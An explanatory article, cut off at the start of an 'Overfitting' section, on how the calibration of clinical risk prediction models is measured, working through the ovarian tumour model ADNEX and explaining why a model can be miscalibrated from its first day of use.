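# Calibration of clinical prediction models: how it is measured and why a model can be miscalibrated from the start

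## What a predicted risk promises, and four levels of calibration

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's characteristics, such as age, blood results or tumour size on a scan, to estimate a probability. This may be the probability that the patient already has a disease, or that they will have an event such as death in hospital or a heart attack within ten years. Doctors use these probabilities to choose treatments, and patients hear them in consultations. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. If 8 or 35 of them do, the model is miscalibrated.

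A model can be miscalibrated from its first day at a hospital, or it can start out well calibrated and become miscalibrated over the years. Both can produce the same poor calibration figures, which accounts for much of the subject's difficulty.

### From characteristics to a decision

Many clinical models are logistic regressions. Here is an invented one for the risk of dying in hospital after an operation:

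log-odds of death = −4.0 + 0.5 × (decades of age above 50) + 0.7 × (diabetes) + 1.1 × (urgent operation)

Diabetes and urgency count as 1 if present and 0 if not. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death, and statisticians call the sum on the right the linear predictor. A 70-year-old with diabetes who needs an urgent operation has a sum of −4.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 1.1 = −1.2. That means odds of 0.30 and a probability of 0.30/1.30, or 23%. For a 60-year-old without diabetes who has a planned operation, the sum is −3.5 and the risk is 3%. The constant, −4.0, is the intercept, which sets the general level of risk. The other three numbers are the coefficients, which set how much each characteristic changes the log-odds.

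Real models have the same form but more terms. EuroSCORE II, a widely used model for death in hospital after heart surgery, has 18 risk factors and an intercept of −5.32 (Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026, *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*). The intercept alone corresponds to a risk of about 0.5%.

Doctors can act on a predicted probability by intervening when it is at or above a threshold. Intervening makes sense when the probability of the event times the benefit of treating it exceeds the probability of no event times the harm of needless treatment. The right threshold is the break-even point, where the odds, p/(1 − p), equal harm divided by benefit. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that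 estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% to decide on advanced rather than conservative surgery. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so a surgeon who follows the rule accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the sensible range at 5% (19 needless operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers).

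None of this works unless the probability means what it appears to mean, and the most familiar measure of a model's quality is blind to that. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the event above those without it. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is coin-tossing and 1 is perfect. Now divide every ADNEX probability by ten. A woman with a risk of 80% drops to 8%, a woman with 20% drops to 2%, and the order of the patients stays exactly as it was, so the AUROC does not change at all. But every woman short of complete certainty now falls under the 10% threshold, and the surgeons would treat cancer after cancer as if it were benign. (Van Calster and colleagues divide by 100, to the same effect.)

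A miscalibrated model can do harm even when no decision threshold is used. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts the chance that fertility treatment leads to a live birth. If its predictions are far too high, it gives couples false hope, however well it ranks them. They also describe a heart-risk equation that overestimated risk and would have selected almost twice as many men for treatment as a calibrated equation with nearly the same AUROC.

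Researchers have nonetheless checked ranking far more often than calibration. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 78 external validations, which test a finished model on patients other than those it was built on. In 68% of them, researchers reported no assessment of calibration.

### Mean and weak calibration

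"Well calibrated" can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) sorted these meanings into four levels, each including the ones below it.

Mean calibration, or calibration-in-the-large, requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. A model can meet this requirement and still give patients the wrong risks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the event, and a model gives half of the patients a risk of 5% and the other half 15%. It predicts 25 + 75 = 100 events, which matches the total. But if the true rates in the two halves are 2% and 18%, then 10 events occur in the first half and 90 in the second. The low predictions are too high, the high predictions are too low, and the errors cancel in the average. These predictions are not extreme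 enough. A model that predicted 2% and 18% when the true rates were 5% and 15% would be too extreme, but its average predicted risk would still equal the event rate.

| Model | Predicted risk (500 patients each) | Observed event rate | Average, predicted and observed | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too modest | 5% and 15% | 2% and 18% | 10% and 10% | about 2 |
| Too extreme | 2% and 18% | 5% and 15% | 10% and 10% | about 0.5 |
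| Same risk for everyone | 10% for all 1,000 | 10% | 10% and 10% | none: no spread to measure |

Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread, which the calibration slope measures. On the log-odds scale, the true risks of 2% and 18% are 2.38 apart, while the predictions of 5% and 15% are only 1.21 apart. The slope of the too-modest model is the ratio of these distances, 1.96. The slope of the too-extreme model is the inverse, 0.51. A weakly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and a calibration intercept (the average error on the log-odds scale) of 0.

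This level is called "weak" because two numbers, the intercept and slope, cannot describe every kind of miscalibration, and because an ordinary logistic regression passes this test automatically on the patients it was built from, even if the model is misspecified. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a skewed blood marker, then fitted a model that used the marker without the logarithm. On those same patients, the intercept and slope were perfect, but a flexible calibration curve, a smoothed plot of the observed event rate against the predicted risk, still deviated from the diagonal.

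### Moderate and strong calibration

Moderate calibration is what most people mean by "calibration". It means that among patients with a predicted risk of x%, x% have the event, for every x the model produces. Researchers check for it with a flexible calibration curve, for which the 2016 paper recommends at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. A moderately calibrated model can fail to meet this standard. For example, the patients with a predicted risk of 15% might be half men whose true risk is 10% and half women whose true risk is 20%. As a group, they would have the event 15% of the time, as predicted, but the prediction would be wrong for every patient.

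Simulations show why strong calibration has been called utopian. They used four predictors with three values each, which makes 81 possible kinds of patient, and gave the fitted model the correct form, an advantage no real modeller has. When the model was tested on 100 patients, many of the 81 kinds contained only one person, so the observed rate was 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 to test it, the 81 points still did not lie on the diagonal of the calibration plot. With ten million patients for each step, they almost did.

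Strong calibration faces several obstacles outside a simulation. The true form of the relation between predictors and outcome is unknown and may not exist. Coefficients estimated from finite samples tend to give predictions that are too extreme. The model would also have to get every nonlinear effect and every interaction between predictors right, which is hopeless once some predictors are continuous. Predictors are measured with error, and that error may differ from place to place. Missing predictors are not an obstacle, since calibration is relative to the predictors a model has. The practical worry is that a modeller who aims for strong calibration will build a model too complicated for the data, which will make its predictions worse.

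Even weak calibration can be hard to achieve. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and built models on samples of them. A model met the criterion if its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the true average (tighter for rare events) and its calibration intercept and slope were within 0.1 of their targets. With 3,000 patients, a penalised logistic regression and two of three large pretrained networks met the criterion in 63% to 83% of samples when the event rate was 10% or 30%, but in only 35% to 50% when it was 3%.

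The main reason to aim for moderate calibration is that it protects against harmful decisions. A model does harm if it leads to worse decisions than treating everyone or treating no one, neither of which requires a model. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces the comparison to two conditions. The model beats treating no one when the event rate among patients above the threshold is higher than the threshold, and it beats treating everyone when the event rate among patients below the threshold is lower than the threshold. A moderately calibrated model meets both conditions on average, as long as it puts some patients on each side. With a 10% threshold, for example, every patient above it has a predicted risk of at least 10%. Because the event rate among patients with the same predicted risk matches that risk, the event rate among all the treated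 patients is also at least 10%. The same reasoning applies in reverse to patients below the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues proved this result in 2016.

The too-extreme model in the table has no such protection. At a threshold of 16%, a doctor would treat the 500 patients with a predicted risk of 18%, of whom 75 have the event and 425 do not. That threshold allows 5.25 needless treatments per useful one, or 394 for 75, so treating no one would have been better. At a threshold of 4%, the doctor would leave untreated the 500 patients with a predicted risk of 2%. Their real rate is 5%, so treating everyone would have been better. With the too-modest model, the doctor would treat no one at 16% and everyone at 4%, which wastes the model's information but is never worse than doing without it. At 10%, either model splits the patients correctly. This is why Hoessly describes moderate calibration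 as sufficient but not necessary for harmless decisions, because a badly calibrated model can still put patients on the right side of a particular threshold.

The guarantee is also modest. A model that gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 10% is moderately calibrated, since 10% of them have the event, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat. Its AUROC is 0.5, and at any threshold it amounts to treating everyone or treating no one. The guarantee doesn't hold for every subgroup either. At a threshold of 12%, the men and women who share a prediction of 15% would all receive treatment, which is a mistake for the men because their true risk is 10%. In the 2016 simulations, a recalibrated model was never worse than the two default policies, but the true model led to better decisions. Strong calibration would therefore be valuable, but it is unattainable.

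### Why a model that is right in one place is wrong in another

In the example of the men and women, the 15% prediction was right because the two groups were equally common. If the model is used in a hospital where 80% of the patients with that prediction are women, 18% of them will have the event, even though neither the model nor any individual's risk has changed. Below the strong level, calibration depends on the population as well as the model, so a model that is calibrated in one population may be miscalibrated in another.

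Two populations can have different overall event rates even when their patients have the same predictor values. For example, one may have better care, longer delays before surgery, or a screening programme that finds disease earlier. A logistic model moved from one population to the other then has the wrong intercept, which makes all its predicted risks too high or too low. No choice of algorithm seems to prevent this. When Ebrahim moved models between real patient populations with different event rates, neither the pretrained networks nor the established methods stayed well calibrated. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to local data without building a new model, largely corrected them with 500 local patients.

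The men and women differed in case mix, the distribution of patient characteristics. Case mix varies even between centres that admit patients by the same rules. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours in which mean age ranged from 43 to 56 across the nine largest centres. A narrower mix also lowers discrimination, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk.

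The relation between predictors and outcome can differ too, and then the coefficients are wrong. According to Riley and colleagues, this can happen when a laboratory uses a different assay for the same marker, when a marker's effect depends on the treatment patients receive, or when doctors define the outcome differently.

In practice these differences occur together. The Wells score sorts patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein into risk groups. Its developers used data from hospital outpatients, and 3% of the low-risk group had a clot. Riley and colleagues report that the figure in general practice was 12%, too high to rule out the diagnosis. General practitioners suspect clots in a different selection of people, which changes both the case mix and the event rate.

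### Wrong from the start, or wrong later

All these differences can arise between two hospitals, or within one hospital over ten years. A model that is already wrong when a site first uses it is miscalibrated from the start, whereas one that fits at first and later stops fitting has decayed. This decay is usually called calibration drift, which *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* defines as a worsening over time in the agreement between predicted and observed event rates. Telling the two apart requires knowing the baseline calibration, which is how well the model fitted at that site when its use began.

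Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues studied a model that appears to have been miscalibrated for its hospital from the start. They applied EuroSCORE II to 1,486 heart operations performed between January 2019 and February 2026 at a hospital in Bogotá, 2,600 metres above sea level. The average predicted risk of death was 3.1%, but the observed rate was 7.9%. Ranking was acceptable, with an AUROC of 0.736, and the calibration slope was 1.04, so the spread of the risks was right but their level was too low. In every full year, deaths were between 1.9 and 4.3 times the predicted number, with no significant trend. The altitude, the large share of urgent operations (81%) or local care may have contributed, but they say their design cannot separate these explanations. When they corrected only the intercept, using data from 2019 to 2021, the ratio of observed to expected deaths in the later years fell from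 2.97 to 1.33. Because the data begin in 2019, they cannot rule out that the model fitted this hospital earlier, though the lack of a trend over seven years gives no sign that it did.

Other models are already miscalibrated when a study begins and become more so during it. At the start of a study of heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, the original EuroSCORE predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, while the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%. Someone who saw only the final figures could not have known that 1.5 points of the 4.8-point error were there at the start.

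## One ovarian cancer model measured in every way

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model from the threshold example, is a convenient case for going through the measures of calibration one by one, because Van Calster and colleagues calculated all of them on the same 894 women. (The journal version of their paper is *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).)

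*ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) lists the model's nine predictors. Three are clinical: the woman's age, her blood level of the protein CA125, and whether the centre examining her is an oncology centre. Six come from an ultrasound scan: the tumour's largest diameter, the proportion of solid tissue, the number of small outgrowths, and the presence of more than ten cyst compartments, of acoustic shadows, and of fluid in the abdomen. ADNEX uses these to calculate the probabilities of five tumour types, one benign and four malignant. The risk of malignancy is the sum of the four malignant probabilities. Its developers fitted the model to data from 5,909 women who had surgery at 24 centres in ten countries between 1999 and 2012. National guidelines in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden include it, and some manufacturers build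 it into their ultrasound machines.

*Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models* (Landolfo, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) uses later data, collected from 894 women at five oncology centres and one other hospital in four countries between 2015 and 2019. All the women were scheduled for surgery, and tissue examination showed that 434 of them (49%) had a malignant tumour.

ADNEX ranked these women well, with an AUROC of 0.91.

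### Level and spread

The simplest calibration measure is the O:E ratio, which divides the number of events by the number the model expected:

O:E = (number of events) / (sum of all predicted probabilities)

The 894 predicted probabilities add up to about 353, so the ratio is 434/353 = 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.29. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimated risk. The average predicted risk was about 40%, and the actual rate was 49%.

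The calibration intercept measures the same error on the log-odds scale. To calculate it, a statistician fits a logistic regression to the validation data with the model's linear predictor L, the log-odds of each predicted probability, as an "offset". That means the regression must take L as it stands, with a coefficient of exactly 1, and can only add a constant:

log-odds of the event = a + L

The calibration intercept, a, is the shift in everyone's log-odds that makes the expected number of events equal the observed number. For ADNEX it was 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01), so the odds of malignancy were on average e^0.81 = 2.25 times what the model predicted. With that shift, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a real risk of 20%, and a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of 69%.

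An O:E ratio of 1.23 seems milder than a 2.25-fold error in the odds, but both describe the same predictions. The O:E ratio has a ceiling when events are common. With an average predicted risk of 40%, it could not exceed 2.5 even if every woman had cancer. For a rare event, where odds and probabilities are nearly equal, the same intercept of 0.81 would give an O:E ratio of about 2.2. Comparing O:E ratios between a model for a common outcome and a model for a rare one can therefore mislead.

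For the calibration slope, the statistician lets the regression choose the coefficient of L as well:

log-odds of the event = α + β × L

The coefficient β is the slope. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so if two women's predicted log-odds differed by 1, their actual log-odds differed by about 0.93. The predictions were slightly too spread out, but the interval includes the ideal value of 1. Although ADNEX's predicted risks were too low, their spread was about right.

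The regression for the slope also produces an intercept, α, which some papers report as if it were the calibration intercept, a. The guide to CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical language R, gives the two separate symbols because they mean different things. The calibration intercept measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low on average. The joint intercept α is the log-odds of the event for a patient whose predicted risk is 50%, since L is 0 for that patient, and a validation sample may contain very few such patients.

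The two intercepts can be far apart. The too-extreme model from the first section has a calibration intercept of 0, because its average prediction was right, but its joint intercept is −0.96. Anyone who mistook the joint intercept for the calibration intercept would conclude that the model greatly overestimated risk. The too-modest model has a joint intercept of +1.89, so the same mistake would make it seem to underestimate risk. The two intercepts agree only when the slope is 1. ADNEX's slope is close enough to 1 that confusing them would do little harm, but readers can't know that from a paper that reports an intercept without specifying which regression produced it.

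### Does the slope measure calibration?

Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, recommended that researchers stop using the term "calibration slope". Of the 40 papers they examined that used the slope, 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration. When they reanalysed a published study, the slope correlated strongly with the AUROC (r = 0.95) and hardly at all with calibration-in-the-large (r = 0.02).

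A model can have a perfect calibration slope and still predict risks that are too high or too low. Adding 2 to the log-odds of every prediction would make the predictions far too high, but the slope would stay the same because the differences between patients' log-odds would not change. ADNEX is a milder, real example. Its slope was compatible with the ideal value of 1, but its predicted risks added up to 81 fewer cancers than surgeons found.

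The calibration slope probably correlates highly with the AUROC because both fall when the predictors are less informative in a new population than in the original one. The model then ranks patients less well, which lowers the AUROC, and its predictions are too spread out, which lowers the slope. The slope still does not measure discrimination, because halving every predicted log-odds doubles the slope without changing the ranking or the AUROC.

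Van Calster and colleagues keep the name "calibration slope" and regard the intercept and slope as two separate dimensions, the height and width of the predictions. In their view, a model needs both to be right, so the slope alone is an incomplete measure. In a later abstract, *Use and misuse of the calibration slope* (2020), Stevens and Poppe came closer to this position. They noted that the paper usually cited as the slope's origin used the word "spread", and proposed that calibration and discrimination are not a dichotomy. The disagreement is therefore largely about terminology. The two groups agree about practice, which is poor. In 17 of the 33 validation papers in the 2020 review, the slope was the only measure of calibration.

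### Curves, and what their summaries lose

An intercept and slope describe a straight line on the log-odds scale. To check whether predictions are right at each level of risk, researchers draw a calibration curve, and there are two common ways to do this.

The grouped version sorts patients by predicted risk and divides them into groups of equal size, for example ten. It plots one point per group, with the average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the event rate on the vertical axis. With ten groups, each point represents about 89 of the 894 women. The smoothed version estimates the event rate at each predicted risk from patients with similar predictions, without grouping them. It uses either a local regression called loess or splines, which are polynomial pieces joined end to end. The model underestimated risk where the points or curve lie above the diagonal.

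Van Calster and colleagues drew both grouped and smoothed calibration plots for ADNEX. The smoothed curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated low and high risks alike. The researchers regard the smoothed plot, with its confidence band, as the one essential piece of evidence on calibration. Grouping can put people with very different predictions together, and the grouped plot changes with the choice of groups.

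Several measures compress the curve into one number. The expected calibration error (ECE) uses the groups, and the integrated calibration index (ICI) and estimated calibration index (ECI) use the smoothed curve:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group) × |average predicted risk − event rate|

ICI = average over patients of |p − o|

ECI = average over patients of (p − o)², divided by the average of (p − overall event rate)²

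Here p is a patient's predicted risk and o is the height of the smoothed curve at that risk. All three measures are 0 for perfect calibration. For ADNEX, the ECE was 0.091, the ICI 0.094 and the ECI 0.105. The ECE and ICI values mean that predicted and observed risk differed by about nine percentage points on average.

None of the three measures has a sign, so they don't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk. ADNEX's average predicted risk was 9.0 percentage points below the event rate, and its average gap regardless of direction was 9.1 points. These figures could be this close only if ADNEX underestimated risk in nearly every group.

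The ECE also depends on how patients are grouped. If all the patients of the too-extreme model go into one group, the average prediction equals the event rate and the ECE is 0. With two groups, one for each predicted risk, the ECE is 0.03. The ICI and ECI don't use groups but depend on the smoother in much the same way, since a smoother that averages over a wide range of risks can hide a real error.

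The ECI also divides a model's errors by a measure of how spread out its predictions are. The too-extreme model is off by three points for every patient, a third of ADNEX's average gap, but its ECI of 0.14 is higher than ADNEX's because its predictions lie within eight points of the overall rate. Software may also scale the ECI differently. The worked example in the CRAN guide has an average gap of 4.7 points, about half of ADNEX's, and an ECI of 0.32. ECI values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same formula.

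Chance inflates all three measures, so even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above 0 in a finite sample. After a refit that brought ADNEX's curve close to the diagonal, its ECE was 0.017, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.019 to 0.050, entirely above the estimate. Van Calster and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 new samples from the same women and recalculating the ECE on each. Redrawing adds random error to every group's event rate, and the ECE counts errors in both directions as miscalibration because it takes absolute values.

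### The Brier score mixes two things

Papers often list the Brier score beside the calibration measures. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. ADNEX had a Brier score of 0.133.

To see what goes into this number, take a set of patients who all have predicted risk p and whose actual event rate is o. Their average squared difference is

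(p − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second does not depend on the accuracy of p. It is largest when o is one half and small when o is close to 0 or 1, which happens when the model separates patients who will have the event from those who won't. The Brier score therefore combines calibration and discrimination, and the total alone does not show how much each contributes.

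Among the three models in the first section's table, the one with the worst Brier score is the only one with no calibration error. It gives everyone the same risk of 10% and scores 0.0900, while the too-modest model scores 0.0845 and the too-extreme one 0.0884.

The Brier score also depends on how common the event is. A model that gives every patient the overall rate scores 0.25 if the rate is 50% and about 0.01 if it is 1%. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by measuring the improvement over such a model, with 0 for no improvement and 1 for perfect prediction. ADNEX's scaled score was 0.47. The Brier score is useful for comparing two models on the same patients, but a good score is not evidence of good calibration.

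### Tests: Hosmer-Lemeshow and the bridge

A different approach is to ask whether the gap between predictions and outcomes is larger than chance would produce. For decades the standard tool was the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which has these steps:

1. Sort the patients by predicted risk and divide them into groups, by convention ten of equal size.
2. In each group, add up the predicted probabilities to get the expected number of events, E, and count the actual events, O.
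3. For each group of n patients, calculate (O − E)² / [E × (1 − E/n)].
4. Add up the ten results and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution. With ten groups it has 8 degrees of freedom on the data used to build the model and 10 on new data.
5. If the total is improbably large, reject the hypothesis that the model is calibrated.

The main problem is that the result depends on the number of patients as much as on the error. Suppose a group has an average predicted risk of 20% and an event rate of 25%. With 100 patients, it contributes (25 − 20)²/16 = 1.6 to the total, which is unremarkable. The same five-point error contributes 15.6 with 1,000 patients and 156 with 10,000. A badly calibrated model will therefore usually pass the test in a small study, while a model whose errors are too small to matter to any patient will fail it in a very large one.

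Researchers still treat passing the test as proof of good calibration. In *Development and validation of a predictive model for chronic pain*, a 2026 study of patients who had lung surgery, the test gave p = 0.765 on the validation data, and the researchers concluded that calibration was excellent. The calibration slope on the same patients was 0.76, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.02, so the data could not rule out a slope as low as that of the too-extreme model, whose predictions were about twice as spread out as they should have been. An external test of a pre-eclampsia model by Al-Rubaie, Askie and colleagues (2018) had a p-value of 0.86, but the sample contained only 25 women with the condition, and the AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing.

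Two other complaints are that the result can change with the number of groups, and that neither the statistic nor the p-value shows where the predictions are wrong, in which direction, or by how much. In response, some researchers give the test less weight. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children*, also from 2026, uses it only to supplement the slope, the intercept and the plots, because the test depends on sample size.

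Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, designed a test that needs no groups and no smoothing. It sorts patients from the lowest predicted risk to the highest and keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction. A patient with a predicted risk of 5% who dies adds 0.95, and one who survives subtracts 0.05. If the model is moderately calibrated, the additions and subtractions balance at every level of risk, and the total wanders around zero. If the model underestimates low risks and overestimates high ones, the total climbs and then falls.

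To turn the path into a test, they divide its height by the square root of T, where T is the sum of p(1 − p) over all patients, and they make each horizontal step proportional to that patient's p(1 − p). For a calibrated model and a large sample, the path then behaves like Brownian motion, the mathematical description of random wandering, whose properties are well known. Two features of the path are informative:

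- Its final height, S, is a z-score for mean calibration. A large positive value means the model underestimated risk overall.
- Its shape on the way there shows whether errors at different risks cancelled out. To isolate the shape, they subtract the straight line from the start of the path to its end. The remainder is a "Brownian bridge", which starts and finishes at zero, and the test uses its greatest distance from zero, B.

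For a calibrated model, S and B are independent in large samples, so Fisher's method can combine their p-values. The statistic −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂) then follows a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom.

They tried the test on data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, and built two models to predict death within 30 days. Both used age, the location of the heart attack, previous heart attacks, severity of heart failure, blood pressure and heart rate. They fitted one model to all 17,796 patients from outside the United States and the other to only 500 of them, of whom about 41 died. They validated both on the 23,034 American patients.

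The two models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.814 and 0.810, and both models' predictions were close to correct on average. The bridge test found no sign of miscalibration in the large-sample model (p = 0.31 for the average, 0.24 for the shape, 0.27 combined). For the 500-patient model, it found no sign of miscalibration in the average (p = 0.49) but did find it in the shape (p < 0.001). The test's path rose until the predicted risk reached about 23%, then fell. The model's predictions were too low by 0.4 percentage points on average below that risk and too high by 8.6 above it. Far more patients were below 23% than above, so the errors cancelled in the overall average.

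Unlike the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, this test comes with a plot that shows where the model is miscalibrated, and it was more powerful in most of the simulations. When the miscalibration was a straight line on the log-odds scale, a test of whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 was even more powerful, as theory predicts, but it could miss curved miscalibration.

Like any significance test, the bridge test is sensitive to sample size, and Sadatsafavi and Petkau warn against using an arbitrary cut-off to declare a model calibrated or not. They recommend the test mainly when good calibration is expected, such as in a second random sample from the same population or after recalibration. The test would add little for ADNEX. Based on the published figures, the final height of its path is about 8, and anything beyond 2 is unusual for a calibrated model. The O:E ratio had already shown this miscalibration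 in a more useful form.

### How many patients a validation needs

The traditional advice is to include at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, which is the patients with the event if events are rarer. The standard error of the logarithm of the O:E ratio is roughly the square root of (1 − event rate)/(number of events). For a rare event and 100 cases that is 0.1, so a perfectly calibrated model could easily show an O:E ratio anywhere from 0.82 to 1.22. With 200 cases the range is 0.87 to 1.15. Slopes and curves need more data than averages do, so the minimum for a flexible curve is 200 patients in each outcome group.

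Newer methods replace the fixed rule with a target precision. The researcher decides how narrow the confidence intervals for the O:E ratio, slope and AUROC should be, calculates how many patients each requires, and uses the largest number. Comparing the calibration of two models often requires even more patients.

Even a fairly large study can estimate the calibration slope imprecisely. In the CRAN guide's example, a model was built on 1,000 simulated patients and tested on 500 more generated by the same process, so the two populations were identical. The slope was nevertheless 0.82, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.98 that excludes 1. Overfitting to 1,000 patients with four predictors should be slight, so most of the shortfall is presumably due to chance. ADNEX, with 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours, easily meets the sample-size advice, but its interval for the slope is still 0.83 to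 1.05.

Most other tests of ADNEX fall short of this. Barreñada and colleagues found 47 external validations published up to May 2023. Among the 36 that were not limited to particular tumour types or patient groups, the median number of malignant tumours was 68, and only 14 included at least 100 benign and 100 malignant tumours. Only four of the 47 reported anything about calibration.

### Refitting ADNEX

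The regression that measures a model's calibration error can also correct it. The simplest correction adds the calibration intercept to everyone's log-odds. Van Calster and colleagues used the next simplest, logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling. It takes α and β from the regression that produced the calibration slope and replaces each woman's log-odds L with α + β × L. For ADNEX, β is 0.93 and α is about 0.8, so a risk of 10% becomes a little over 20%, and a risk of 4% becomes about 10%.

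The nine predictors keep their relative weights, so the ranking of the women by predicted risk does not change. The AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it stayed at 0.911. Improving the ranking would require better predictors or new coefficients.

| Measure | Target | Before refit | After refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| O:E ratio | 1 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
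| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| ICI | 0 | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| ECI | 0 | 0.105 | 0.002 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.133 | 0.118 |

The O:E ratio, intercept and slope are perfect because the refit used the same 894 women, and a logistic regression always has these values on the data it was fitted to. The refitted model still has to be tested on later patients. In the Bogotá heart-surgery study, the corrected model still underestimated deaths in the later years. Whether a hospital should recalibrate at all depends on why the predictions were wrong, a question that comes up with the prostate and sepsis models.

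Oddly, several popular performance scores got worse after the refit. All of them are calculated by classifying women as high or low risk at a threshold, here the usual 10%, and comparing the classes with the outcomes.

| At the 10% threshold | Before refit | After refit |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumours classed as high risk | 414 | 427 |
| Malignant tumours classed as low risk | 20 | 7 |
| Benign tumours classed as high risk | 164 | 269 |
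| Benign tumours classed as low risk | 296 | 191 |
| Accuracy (share classed correctly) | 79% | 69% |
| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Raising everyone's estimated risk moved 118 women from the low-risk class to the high-risk class, of whom 13 had cancer and 105 did not. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a needless advanced operation, so it fell, with 92 fewer women correctly classified. The F1 score, which combines the share of cancers detected with the share of women classified as high-risk who have cancer, also fell.

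But the 10% threshold allows nine needless operations per cancer, and here there were about eight. Net benefit uses the same nine-to-one ratio. It subtracts one ninth of the number of benign tumours classed as high risk from the number of cancers classed as high risk, then divides the result by the number of women. Net benefit rose only slightly because 13 of the 118 women, or 11%, had cancer. That is close to the 10% at which a surgeon should be indifferent between operating and not operating.

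The old, miscalibrated ADNEX looked more accurate because its 10% threshold was really a threshold of a little over 20%, which is closer to the 50% threshold at which accuracy is highest. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure "proper" if, on average, no model can score better than the one with the correct probabilities. Neither accuracy nor F1 is proper at a 10% threshold.

They showed how misleading an improper measure can be in a simulation with known true risks. One distorted model cut every true risk below the overall event rate of 30% to a tenth and pushed every higher one towards 100%, so that 20% became 2% and 40% became 94%. The discrimination slope, the difference between the average prediction for patients with the event and for those without, was better for this model (0.32) than for the true one (0.16). The Brier score, which is proper, was better for the true model (0.18)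 than for the distorted one (0.27). A hospital that chose between the old and the refitted ADNEX by accuracy would keep the version that gives women the wrong risks.

### Why were the risks too low?

ADNEX underestimated the risk of malignancy in these 894 women, but the cause cannot be identified from their data because several things differed from the development data at once.

The development and validation data came from different periods. At least two years passed between the last woman in the development data and the first in the validation data, and as many as twenty between the earliest and the latest. The set of hospitals also differed, with 24 centres in ten countries for development and six centres in four countries for validation. ADNEX accounts for whether a centre specialises in cancer, but not for one oncology centre receiving more difficult referrals than another.

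The choice of patients may matter most. Both datasets include only women whom doctors had selected for surgery, and nearly half of those in the validation had cancer, compared with a median of 28% in the validations that Barreñada and colleagues examined. A high cancer rate doesn't by itself make a model underestimate risk. If doctors select women for surgery using only the nine predictors, the mix of patients changes, but the risk for a woman with given predictor values does not. If they also use something that ADNEX leaves out, such as an experienced examiner's impression that a tumour looks harmless, some benign tumours are never operated on, and cancer is more common among the women who have surgery than their predictor values suggest. We can't tell from the published figures whether this happened at the six hospitals.

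Earlier studies can't show whether ADNEX had decayed at the six hospitals, because they did not report results for single centres. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (2020) says that previous validations in women who had surgery found good overall calibration. The intercept of 0.81 in 2015–2019 looks like a decline from that, but ADNEX's predictions may have been too low at these hospitals from the start.

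## Models miscalibrated by their training: small samples and rebalanced data

The possible explanations for ADNEX's low predictions all involve differences between the women in its development data and the women in the validation. But a model can also be miscalibrated for patients just like those in its development data, and this kind of error is present at every hospital from the first day. It often arises because developers estimate too many coefficients from too few events, or because they rebalance the training data until patients with and without the event are equally common.

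### Overfitting

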